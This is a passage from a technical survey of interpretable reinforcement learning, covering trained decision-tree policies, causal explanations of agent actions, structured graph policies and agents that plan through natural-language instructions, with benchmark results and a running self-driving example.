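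Hardening lowers return because training optimised the blend of leaves. For a soft test of whether the gap is over 40 m, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $p$ is 0.73 at 45 m. Suppose the "far" leaf keeps going with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4, while the "near" leaf always brakes. The soft tree then brakes with probability $0.73 \times 0.4 + 0.27 \times 1 = 0.56$. The hardened tree sends the state only to the "far" leaf and keeps going. Reducing a test to one feature moves the boundary further. Over an episode, these changed actions lead the agent into states that training never prepared the tree for.

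Steeper sigmoids would bring the soft tree closer to the hard one, but they also remove the gradient. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 5 cuts the slope at 45 m from about 0.04 to less than a billionth, so training on that state no longer changes the test.

Silva and colleagues report that their soft trees matched or outperformed a neural network in every domain, and that discrete trees earned up to seven times the average reward of a batch-trained decision tree. Marton and colleagues, who later used hardened soft trees as a comparison, found that hardening severely reduced performance. Return fell from 500 to 128 on CartPole and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum, where the agent swings up a hanging arm and balances it. The hardened trees averaged 16.5 nodes after pruning, but they performed too poorly to be useful.

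*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) presents interpretable continuous control trees, which harden during training. When the tree acts, each test compares one feature with a threshold and sends the whole state down one branch. When the algorithm calculates gradients, it treats the test as if it were still a sigmoid. The gradient from this straight-through estimator is inexact, but the policy that collects the rewards already has its final form.

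Paleja and colleagues tested these trees in six domains, four of them driving tasks. In driving, the trees matched the baselines or outperformed them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the small, successful trees have linear functions in their leaves. For example, a leaf might set acceleration to 0.05 times the gap minus 0.1 times the speed. This suits a car that can accelerate by any amount, but it is harder to read than a leaf with the single action "brake".

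### Turning each test into an action

Topin and colleagues change the problem and leave the learning algorithm largely intact. In an Iterative Bounding MDP, the policy's input is a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state, rather than the state itself. These bounds start as wide as possible. Besides its ordinary actions, the agent can test whether a feature is above some value. Each test tightens a bound and incurs a small penalty, but doesn't change the state of the original problem.

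In the highway example, the agent might check whether the gap is above 40 m, then whether the left lane is free, then whether its speed is above 20 m/s. After finding that the gap is short, the lane is blocked and the speed is high, it brakes. The car then advances one time step, and the bounds reset.

Since the policy depends only on the bounds, the same answers always lead to the same next question or action, which makes it a decision tree. A network can therefore learn the policy and then be converted exactly into a tree. The designer queries the network at the widest bounds, records its question as the root, and repeats this with the bounds each answer gives until every branch ends in an ordinary action. The penalty discourages unnecessary questions, and a designer can cap the tree's depth by forbidding questions after a fixed number.

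Topin and colleagues compared VIPER with three versions of their own method, running 50 trials of each with no depth cap. On PrereqWorld, where the agent makes an item from prerequisites, both methods earned about the best possible return of −4. The directly trained trees had an average depth of about 4, against nearly 6 for VIPER's. On PotholeWorld, the best version of their method earned 49.2, against 46.3 for VIPER, with trees of similar depth. The version trained with PPO produced trees that averaged only one level of tests and earned 45.4, barely more than always taking the first lane.

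That shallow tree was an early sign of a wider problem. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tested the method on seven toy classification tasks. Each had 16 data points and two features, and a tree of depth 2 could classify every point correctly. Neither the modified PPO nor a related algorithm found the best tree consistently. PPO often ended with a tree that checked no features. Early in training, checking a feature only brings a penalty, because the agent hasn't yet learned how to use the result. It therefore learns to stop checking features before it discovers that two checks in a row would increase its reward.

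To find the cause, they replaced the networks with exact tables, and the algorithm then found the best tree every time. When they replaced the policy's table with a network again, the results became poor within a few iterations. Networks that estimated action values also made many runs fail. This is a serious weakness, because the main attraction of Iterative Bounding MDPs was that they let designers use networks. Kohler and colleagues found a reliable alternative for classification, where an answer doesn't affect which example comes next. For sequential tasks such as driving, finding an algorithm that provably reaches the best tree remained an open problem.

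Vos and Verwer also say that the method requires a complete specification of the original MDP. That seems too strong, because Topin and colleagues used ordinary trial-and-error algorithms and needed only bounded features and control over when the environment advances.

### Refitting the tree after every batch

Vos and Verwer's own method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), uses gradients without differentiating the tree. It calculates how the action probabilities should change in each visited state, then fits a new tree to the improved probabilities. It starts from a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and each round goes as follows:

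1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps.
2. Estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. A separate network predicts returns for this purpose and plays no part in the finished policy.
3. In each visited state, calculate target probabilities that favour the better actions.
4. Fit a regression tree, whose leaves hold one probability per action, to these targets. Keep it only if it improves the training objective.

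The target for a state is

$$Y = \sigma\left(l + \eta \nabla L(l)\right),$$

where $l$ contains the logarithms of the present probabilities, $L$ is the objective, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into probabilities. Suppose "brake" and "keep going" both have probability 0.5, and the car braked with a result one unit better than expected. With $\eta = 1$, and counting that step alone, the target for braking rises to 0.73. States with similar targets then tend to end up in the same leaf.

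Every tenth round, DTPO gives each leaf only its most probable action and evaluates the resulting policy. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best policy it evaluated. Because each round builds a new tree, DTPO can correct a bad test at the root, which Conservative Q-Improvement cannot do. But each batch must contain enough experience to rebuild everything worth keeping from the previous tree.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, allowing both at most 16 leaves. VIPER had the higher mean return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. VIPER copied a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values. The following results also include a network trained with PPO:

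| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN, VIPER's teacher | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |

In the first three rows, VIPER's teacher was poor while the PPO network did well. A designer could have copied the PPO network instead, so DTPO's wins there show the danger of a bad teacher more than the value of direct training. Tic-tac-toe is better evidence for DTPO, because the teacher was excellent but the tree copied from it performed much worse, as the imitation gap would predict. The results on Frozen lake (a maze with slippery ground) and Pendulum favor copying. Both networks and the copied trees did well on these tasks, but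 DTPO did not find a comparable tree.

These are averages over only three training runs. In a separate experiment, Vos and Verwer took the best of six runs at each tree size. With 16 leaves, DTPO did better than VIPER on a harder version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down, although VIPER had been slightly ahead on that task in the averages. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about the same overall.

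### Hard tests with approximate gradients

SYMPOL, from Marton and colleagues, applies the straight-through estimator to trees with one feature per test and, in tasks with separate actions, one action per leaf. Every node stores a score and a threshold for each feature. When the tree acts, it uses only the feature with the highest score and rounds the sigmoid to 0 or 1:

$$\text{test}(s) = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_k - \tau_k)}}\right),$$

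where $k$ is the chosen feature and $\tau_k$ its threshold. During gradient calculations, the algorithm ignores the rounding and the choice of a single feature. The unused scores can therefore grow until another feature takes over the test.

To keep training stable, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on, ending with 128 times the starting amount, and increases the batch size at the same rate. It also shrinks the feature scores and leaf values slightly at each update, so that early choices don't become too hard to reverse. A full network estimates returns during training, as in DTPO. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the method and argues that it can extend to any gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm.

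Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees copied from a network by a simpler relative of VIPER, which they found did about as well as VIPER for small trees. Each score is an average over 25 test episodes:

| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
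| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

After pruning, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, while the copied trees averaged 60 at depth 5 and 292 at depth 8. On small grid worlds, the methods often scored nearly the same, but on one grid with lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95, compared with 0.46 and 0.80 for the copied trees and 0.76 for the network.

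SYMPOL clearly did better than these copied trees on Pendulum and LunarLander, but other researchers have copied networks into trees more successfully. Ringer and Tokic's pruned copy for LunarLander scored 206 with 32 leaves, or 63 nodes, in a version with continuous thrust. VIPER's 16-leaf trees averaged −207 on Vos and Verwer's Pendulum, which allows only full torque in either direction. The task versions and training budgets differ, so these figures don't show which method is better, but they suggest that Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with weak copies. SYMPOL's score of −57 on LunarLander is far below the network's 241, even though SYMPOL loses nothing by hardening. The gap comes from the limits of a small tree or from the difficulty of finding a good one.

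### Searching for the best tree

If the designer knows the whole MDP, including every transition probability, a solver can search for the best tree without trial and error. OMDT, an earlier method by Vos and Verwer, expresses this search as a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program needs variables for every state, so large problems are slow to solve. Xiong and colleagues report that OMDT took hours to overtake VIPER on tic-tac-toe.

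SPOT divides the work into rounds. It first calculates the action values $Q^{\text{old}}$ of the current tree, then searches for a tree $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \Phi_i \, Q^{\text{old}}(i, \pi(i)),$$

where $i$ runs over the states and $\Phi_i$ weights each one, in theory by how often the current tree visits it. With the old values held fixed, the solver can score each state separately.

The search uses branch and bound, which divides the possible trees into groups and calculates a score that no tree in each group can exceed. If this limit is below the score of a tree already found, the solver discards the whole group. SPOT calculates the limit quickly by scoring each state with whichever tree in the group is best for that state, even if the trees differ between states. It branches only on the tests and leaf actions, however many states there are, and it can run the calculations in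 parallel. For one round of a network-protocol problem with 4,093 states, a commercial solver took 11,528 seconds and SPOT took 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT on nine MDPs of 256 to 7,958 states, giving each method an hour. SPOT had the higher return on five of the nine at depth 3, which allows eight leaves, and on seven at depth 4. They also started SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. On the network-protocol problem at depth 3, this raised the normalised return from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64. Some of the other large percentage gains they report start from returns close to zero, such as a rise from 0.0005 to 0.003. On the tiger-and-antelope game, SPOT's return was about 20% below OMDT's when it started from the OMDT tree.

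Given enough time, each round of SPOT finds the best tree for the old action values. But Xiong and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to an optimal policy only when a tree of the permitted size can represent one. The imitation gap arises when no such tree exists, so the proof doesn't cover it. They also didn't compare SPOT with distilled trees.

### Whether direct training beats copying

Direct training does not yet beat copying in general. In the broadest comparison, VIPER, which uses copying, won more often than DTPO, which trains the tree directly. SYMPOL's largest wins were over copied trees that seem weaker than those other researchers have made. None of these studies compared its method with INTERPRETER, whose difference features let copied trees do more with fewer leaves.

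The case for direct training is strongest when the tree must be very small or the available teacher is poor. With a good teacher and room for 16 leaves or more, copying is a sensible first choice, though it can still fail, as it did on tic-tac-toe. Both methods produce the same kind of tree, so a designer can run both and keep the tree with the higher return at an acceptable size. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, DTPO usually took at most two hours, while training a DQN and copying it could take eight.

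## Causal models that answer why an agent acted

When the highway car brakes, anyone who reads its decision tree can see which tests led to that action, such as whether the gap was under 40 m. A passenger who asks "Why did you brake?" probably wants a different answer, such as that the car was about to hit the one in front. The passenger may also ask why the car didn't keep going. Answering either question requires knowing what the actions lead to. A decision tree policy doesn't contain that knowledge, whether researchers copied the policy from a network or trained it directly.

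In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that a causal model can explain why an agent acted. They draw on a prominent theory in cognitive science that people understand the world through causes and effects, and explain an event by comparing it with events that did not happen. They also cite Lim, Dey and Avrahami, who found that people most wanted a system to answer "why" and "why not" questions, and McClure and Hilton, who found that the goal matters most when people explain an action. If that is right, even a policy that people can read in full doesn't tell them what they most want to know, which is why the agent acted as it did.

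### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each variable from its causes. Madumal and colleagues use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, in which a model is a pair $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{F})$ with $\mathcal{S} = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R})$. The exogenous variables $\mathcal{U}$ get their values from outside the model, and the endogenous variables $\mathcal{V}$ get theirs from the equations $\mathcal{F}$, one per variable. $\mathcal{R}$ gives the values each variable can take.

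In the highway example, the gap one second from now, $g'$, depends on the present gap $g$, the car's own speed during that second $v'$, and the speed $w$ of the car in front:

$$g' = g + w - v'.$$

The speed of the car in front, $w$, is exogenous because nothing in the model determines it. If the gap is 25 m, the car in front is doing 20 m/s and the highway car slows to 22 m/s, the next gap is 23 m.

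A designer can use such equations to work out the effect of setting a variable, which may differ from what past observations suggest. Someone who sees a car travelling at 22 m/s may guess that traffic is heavy and expect a short gap, but slowing a car down to 22 m/s makes its gap longer than it would otherwise have been. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a value that somebody sets, $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$ can differ from $P(Y \mid X = x)$.

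We can use the same equations to answer questions about what would have happened, in three steps called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the car braked to 22 m/s and the gap went from 25 m to 23 m. Abduction infers the exogenous value from these facts, $w = 20$. The action step replaces the car's speed with 28 m/s, its speed if it had not braked. Prediction then computes the gap that would have resulted, $25 + 20 - 28 = 17$ m.

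### The action influence model

Madumal and colleagues add the agent's actions to this framework and call the result an action influence model. Each arrow in its graph is labelled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action, or set of actions, that affects it. The rewards are the variables with no outgoing arrows. In their main example, an agent plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies, in a reduced version with four actions and nine state variables. The size of the agent's army depends on its supply depots and barracks, but only when it trains soldiers, so the equation for army size belongs to the training action.

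A small graph for the highway car could have these arrows:

```
speed now       -- brake or keep going -->  next speed
left lane free  -- move left           -->  next gap
gap now         -- any action          -->  next gap
next speed      -- any action          -->  next gap
next gap        -- any action          -->  no collision (reward)
next speed      -- any action          -->  time near target speed (reward)
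```

A person draws the arrows, and the program learns the equations while the agent trains. It stores every step of experience and later learns from random batches of these steps. A step in which the car braked updates only the equations for braking. After enough such steps, a linear regression might find that braking reduces the speed by 6 m/s in one second. Since $w$ is not among the car's features, the equation for the next gap would have to use something like the average speed of traffic, say 20 m/s, in its place. Madumal and colleagues accept this kind of approximation because the equations only have to be good enough for explanations.

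To answer "Why did you brake?", the program starts at the next speed, the variable that braking changes directly, and follows the arrows to the rewards. Reporting every variable on a long chain would overwhelm people, so the program keeps only the first variable, those immediately before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. With a gap of 25 m and a speed of 28 m/s, the answer would be roughly "To slow down to 22 m/s and keep a gap of 23 m, because the goal is to avoid a collision."

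That answer is slightly simplified. The definition includes every reward on the chain, whether the action raises or lowers it. If the target speed is 28 m/s, braking reduces the car's speed reward, yet the definition taken literally would list staying near the target speed as one of the goals. The StarCraft II agent's goals, destroying enemy units and destroying buildings, don't conflict in this way, but the rewards in many design problems do. For those problems, the program would need to report whether the action raises or lowers each reward.

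To answer "Why didn't you keep going?", the program simulates that action, which gives a next speed of 28 m/s and a next gap of 17 m. It then leaves out everything that is the same for both actions and contrasts the rest: "Because keeping going would leave a gap of 17 m instead of 23 m, and the goal is to avoid a collision." To answer "Why didn't you move left?", it uses the equation for moving into an occupied lane, which gives a gap of zero.

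The worked example from Madumal and colleagues differs slightly from their formal definition, which simulates what building barracks would lead to. In the example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and somebody asks why it is building a depot instead of another barracks. The program compares the single depot with a situation in which there are three, where the agent would have chosen barracks. It answers that the agent is building the depot to have more of them, in order to destroy more units and buildings. On the highway, an answer of that kind would be "because the gap is under 40 m", but the 40 m threshold belongs to the car's policy and isn't in the causal graph.

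### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with 30 in each of four groups. One group saw only video of the agent playing. Another read explanations from an earlier method, which names a variable that the action is likely to increase. The third group received abstract causal explanations, and the fourth received more detailed ones.

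Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, receiving a sentence and the relevant part of the graph. Finally, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0, for a maximum of 16.

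| Group | Mean prediction score |
|---|---|
| Abstract causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant-variable explanations | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

Participants given abstract causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given video alone (p = 0.006) or the earlier method (p = 0.034). The group given detailed causal explanations did not differ significantly from any other. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the two groups without causal explanations had learned very little about predicting the agent. When Madumal and colleagues gave no credit for "I don't know", the abstract-explanation group still led.

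Participants also rated the abstract causal explanations significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than those from the earlier method, but they did not report understanding the agent significantly better. Compared with video alone, only the rating for sufficient detail differed significantly. None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

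So the explanations helped people predict the agent, at least in a game with nine variables and fairly linear effects. The study had no group that read the agent's policy as a decision tree, so it can't show that explaining causes and effects helps more than showing rules.

### Distal explanations

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first examines how people themselves explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty participants watched a StarCraft II agent. Ten were given causal explanations, ten the earlier kind and ten none. Over eight rounds, each person predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation of its behaviour. The researchers sorted the contents of the 240 explanations by hand.

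People most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game. They mentioned time next most often, usually by referring to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers to attack. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third. For example, water from a storm freezes overnight, so somebody can slip on it and have an accident. A distal explanation includes the later action that the present one makes possible.

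The researchers also wanted to correct a fault in action influence models. The structural equations describe the environment, so an explanation made from them shows why an action would be a good idea, and the agent may have chosen it for some other reason. They therefore combined the causal graph with a model of the agent's choices:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's recorded states and actions, with no more leaves than there are actions. If the agent already runs on a tree, skip this step.
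2. For the action in question, collect the tests on the path to its leaf.
3. Keep only the tests whose variables lie on the action's causal chain in the graph.
4. Predict the later action that this one enables, using a small recurrent neural network trained on sequences of the agent's play.
5. Put the remaining tests, the later action and the goals into a sentence.

For the highway car, the explanation might be, "Because the gap is 25 m, which is under 40 m, the car brakes so that it can move left later, and the goal is to avoid a collision." The decision tree supplies the 40 m threshold, which the causal graph lacked. To answer a "why not" question, the program changes a feature's value to just past the threshold nearest the leaf, then reruns the tree to check whether it outputs the other action.

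Predicting the agent from a tree also worked better than predicting it from the structural equations. To get a prediction from the equations, Madumal and colleagues had calculated how much each action would change its variable and chosen the action with the largest change, on the assumption that the agent is close to optimal. The tree needs no such assumption:

| Task | Best structural equations | Small tree |
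|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The limit on leaves has a drawback that these averages don't show. The highway tree has three actions but four leaves, because "keep going" appears twice. A three-leaf copy would have to drop one, most likely the rare leaf where the car keeps going in slow, dense traffic. That leaf is the design fault that a reader of the full tree could have found. If a network drove the car with the same fault, the three-leaf explanation would not show it.

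In the main evaluation, 90 participants each worked through three scenarios with no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. In the adversarial and rescue scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative one, they built a series of structures together with the agent and had to choose the action of their own that would best support it. These are the shares of correct answers:

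| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario. They did significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario, which was also the only one where participants rated them significantly higher on all four measures of quality. The researchers leave the reason open, but a likely one is that a partner has to prepare for what the agent will do later, which a distal explanation describes.

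The causal explanations did less well here than in the earlier study. Compared with no explanation, they helped significantly only in the adversarial scenario, and even there one of the two statistical tests fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). With 30 people per combination of scenario and explanation, each giving only four answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the evidence that a causal chain on its own helps people predict an agent comes mostly from the earlier study.

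### Explanations that fit the wrong policy

For both methods, someone must draw the causal graph in advance. Madumal and colleagues argue that stating the direction of causes is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that the graph can be tested against data. Their argument seems fair for a game with nine variables. In *Distal Explanations*, however, the researchers drew every graph by hand and acknowledge that this may not be feasible in larger domains.

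A correct graph can also produce a false explanation. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained in sunny California that learns to treat a blue sky as a sign that it is safe to accelerate. Suppose the highway car's network has similarly learned to brake under a grey sky. If asked why the car braked, the program would follow the arrows from speed to gap to collision and answer that the car braked to avoid a collision. Braking does lengthen the gap, but this car braked because the sky was grey, and the program would give the same answer for a well-trained car.

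This is a serious weakness in early design, because the explanation sounds most reassuring when the policy is at fault. Adding a tree doesn't necessarily fix it. The tree might well test whether the sky is grey, but the third step above would remove that test as irrelevant, because sky colour isn't on any causal chain to the reward. A designer looking for faults should read the removed tests before reading the explanation.

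### Learning the graph

The causal graph can be learned from data instead of drawn by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) does this without prior knowledge of the causal structure, and explains actions by the causal chains that lead from them to rewards. The learned model is also accurate enough to help train the agent. However, it still models the environment rather than the agent's policy.

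In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) fit a graph to the behaviour of a trained agent. They also drop the link between arrows and actions, because such arrows can be trivial in a game with many units. For example, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base only shows people what they can already see. In MicroRTS, a simplified war game, their variables are counts, such as the number of friendly barracks or enemy heavy units.

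CausalXRL replays the agent's games and records these variables whenever one of them changes. For every ordered pair of variables, it fits a model that predicts the change in one, $i$, from the value of the other, $j$, and of all the rest. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, known as BART, that also gives a range of uncertainty. The program then calculates the effect of raising $j$ by one unit while holding the other variables $x$ fixed:

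$$\tau_{ji} = f(j = 1, x) - f(j = 0, x).$$

It draws an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if the middle 95% of the estimates all have the same sign. Building the graph for 14 variables, which form 182 ordered pairs, took half a second. Two standard methods, which test for statistical independence, took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds. A global graph summarises all the games, while a local one shows the strength of each effect in a single state.

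The calculation is valid only if no variable outside the list affects both variables joined by an arrow. Suppose the highway car brakes in fog, fog also makes collisions more likely, and fog is not on the list. The records would show more collisions after braking, and the program might identify braking as the cause.

People therefore still matter, because they choose the variables. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing them that would suit early design. Experts watch replays and suggest variables independently, discuss any they disagree on while watching the same clip, and then vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. A single expert can change the outcome by finding a clip in which a proposed variable fails.

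To check fidelity, Zhang and colleagues predicted the agent's actions from the variables with arrows into the action, and compared the results with predictions from linear models and decision trees that used all the features:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
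| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did better than the tree on three of the four tasks, with the largest margin on the most complex one. The tree did better on CartPole. But the test included only states where the graph had at least one arrow into the action. The predictions also came from the BART models behind the graph, which are far too large to read, so a person looking at the arrows would probably predict less accurately.

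Eight experienced strategy-game players then tried the system on MicroRTS. Each answered some prediction questions with a local causal graph, and others with earlier game states and SHAP values, a common measure of how much each feature contributes to a decision. They got all eight questions right with the graph and four of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues did not design the study for statistical comparison and present the result only as suggestive. One example question was which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, which people can largely answer by following the graph's arrows.

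The experts gave the local graphs average trust ratings of 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5, but there are no ratings for an alternative, so these can't be compared with the null result of 2020. Some graphs needed explaining. One expert was puzzled by a pair of negative arrows between friendly ranged and heavy units until the experimenter helped the expert see that the agent was trading off one kind of unit against the other. That pair of arrows disappeared from a global graph when Zhang and colleagues raised the required certainty from 95% to 99%.

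Zhang and colleagues state that the graph is a surrogate for the agent's behaviour and does not recover its internal reasoning. CausalXRL could reveal that a car brakes when the sky is grey, but only if the experts had thought to include sky colour. Like any post hoc explanation, the graph may not match what the agent does in some states.

### Policies built as graphs

*Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis (Zhu, 2026), closes that gap by making the graph itself the policy. It defines a structured policy as a graph whose nodes are either named variables (observations, intermediate quantities or actions) or operations such as adding or taking a maximum. Each connection has a weight, and most variables have only a few connections.

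Zhu's smallest example is a policy that keeps a car at 60. One node holds the desired speed, and the next subtracts the current speed from it. At a current speed of 40, the difference is 20, so the policy presses the accelerator in proportion to the difference and doesn't brake. At 75, the difference is −15, so the policy brakes. Sky colour isn't connected to either pedal, so it cannot affect them.

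To build a larger policy, a person describes how to do the task in ordinary language, such as "slow down when there is a corner ahead". A large language model lists the variables, plans the connections, decides whether each effect is positive or negative, and writes the graph as code. Behaviour cloning then fits the weights to a few demonstrations. When Zhu started from random weights instead of weights with these signs, success on Lunar Lander fell from 89% to 70%.

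The Lunar Lander policy has only 15 weights. Given the same demonstrations, it succeeded at least 7 percentage points more often than a network with 25 times as many parameters, and at least 20 points more often than a network about its own size. On a car racing task, a policy learned from ten demonstrations earned a reward of 922, slightly more than the 913 earned by the human who gave them. These results are encouraging, but both tasks have readable inputs and strategies that people can easily put into words. Zhu expects the method to fail on tasks where people can't describe the strategy, such as controlling a four-legged robot.

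Zhu also analysed a study of 34 members of the public, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half taught a racing car with instructions and demonstrations, revising both as they watched it drive. The other half trained an ordinary network with demonstrations alone. The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the training track, but the first group's structured policies needed 44% less demonstration data. They were also significantly faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions and with random errors added to the controls. The policies did worse when the language model designed a graph without the participants' instructions, so the instructions did help.

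The participants didn't seem to know how well their cars would generalise. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked how they expected their cars to do on unseen tracks, even though the structured policies did better there. Only the group that taught structured policies could read an English summary of the car's strategy, which the language model wrote before the policy's weights were trained.

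Such a summary can be wrong about the finished policy. In pilot tests, the graph connected the car's rotation to its steering, with a weight that was supposed to be negative so that the car would steer against any wobble. But in the demonstrations the car was usually going round a bend, so it rotated in the direction it was being steered. The fitted weight came out positive and made the car wobble more. This is the same confusion of seeing with doing, even though the graph's connections were sensible. A designer can still check the weight, because it has a name and an expected sign.

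A structured policy accurately shows which variables led to an action, but its graph ends at the action, so it can't show that braking lengthens the gap or that continuing would have left a gap of 17 m. To answer the passenger, a designer would also need a causal model of the road.

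## Agents that plan in natural language

The English summary of a structured policy can be wrong because the car doesn't use it to choose actions. A designer can make the actions depend on language by splitting the policy into two models. The instructor writes an instruction based on the state, and the executor reads the instruction and chooses the actions. The highway car might write "slow down, then move left when the lane is free" before it brakes, so a passenger could read the plan first.

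### The case for language

The main argument for language is that it is compositional. In the definition used in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2021), the meaning of a complex expression comes from the meanings of its parts and the rules for combining them. For example, ten verbs and twenty nouns make 200 two-word instructions. An agent that has learned the 30 words might follow instructions it has never seen, whereas an agent with a separate code for each instruction would have to learn all 200. Program code is also compositional, but fewer people can read it.

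*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) adds that language lets people form abstractions and communicate plans and intentions, which agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning usually can't do. One instruction can cover many steps. If the highway car chooses an action ten times a second, a five-second lane change takes 50 decisions. A decision tree would show 50 paths from root to leaf, while the instructor would write one sentence. A driver or a doctor could read such a sentence without special training and object to it before the agent acts.

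Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, whose work on changes of meaning comes up below, write the two parts as probabilities. The instructor $I$ picks a message $m$ after observing $o$, and the executor $E$ picks an action $a$ after reading the message and observing $o$ as well. Together they form a single policy:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_m I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m, o).$$

The reward depends on the action, not the message, so it doesn't require the message to mean what a person would take it to mean. The training data or the design has to ensure that.

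### Instructions in a strategy game

In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) took the meanings of instructions from people. They designed a war game with seven types of unit, each strong against some types and weak against others, and had pairs of people play it against simple programs. One person could act only by writing instructions, while the other controlled the units and had to carry out the instructions rather than try to win. The pairs played 5,392 games and produced 76,045 instructions, about two-thirds of them unique, along with the actions that followed. The instructions ranged from simple orders to build a unit to more intricate ones such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine".

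Hu and colleagues then trained an instructor and an executor to imitate the two roles. The best instructor chose from the 500 most common instructions and also decided when to issue a new one. For comparison, they trained an agent to imitate the players' actions directly, with no instructions. Every version played against this direct imitator:

| How the executor represents an instruction | Wins | Losses | Draws |
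|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions (direct imitation) | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| A separate code for each instruction | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Its words, ignoring their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Its words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

The full system's win rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than the direct imitator's win rate against itself. Representing each instruction as a separate code gave a gain of 8.4 points, so about half of the improvement came from having instructions. The rest came from reading them as words. Word order matters because "attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon" contain the same words but mean different things.

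The instructor also benefited from composition. When Hu and colleagues lengthened its list from 50 instructions to 500, the win rate rose from 47.8% to 57.9% for the version that read words in order, but went from 44.6% to 43.1% for the version that gave each instruction a separate code. The word-based instructors could also learn from the thousands of human instructions that weren't on the list, which the other version had to skip.

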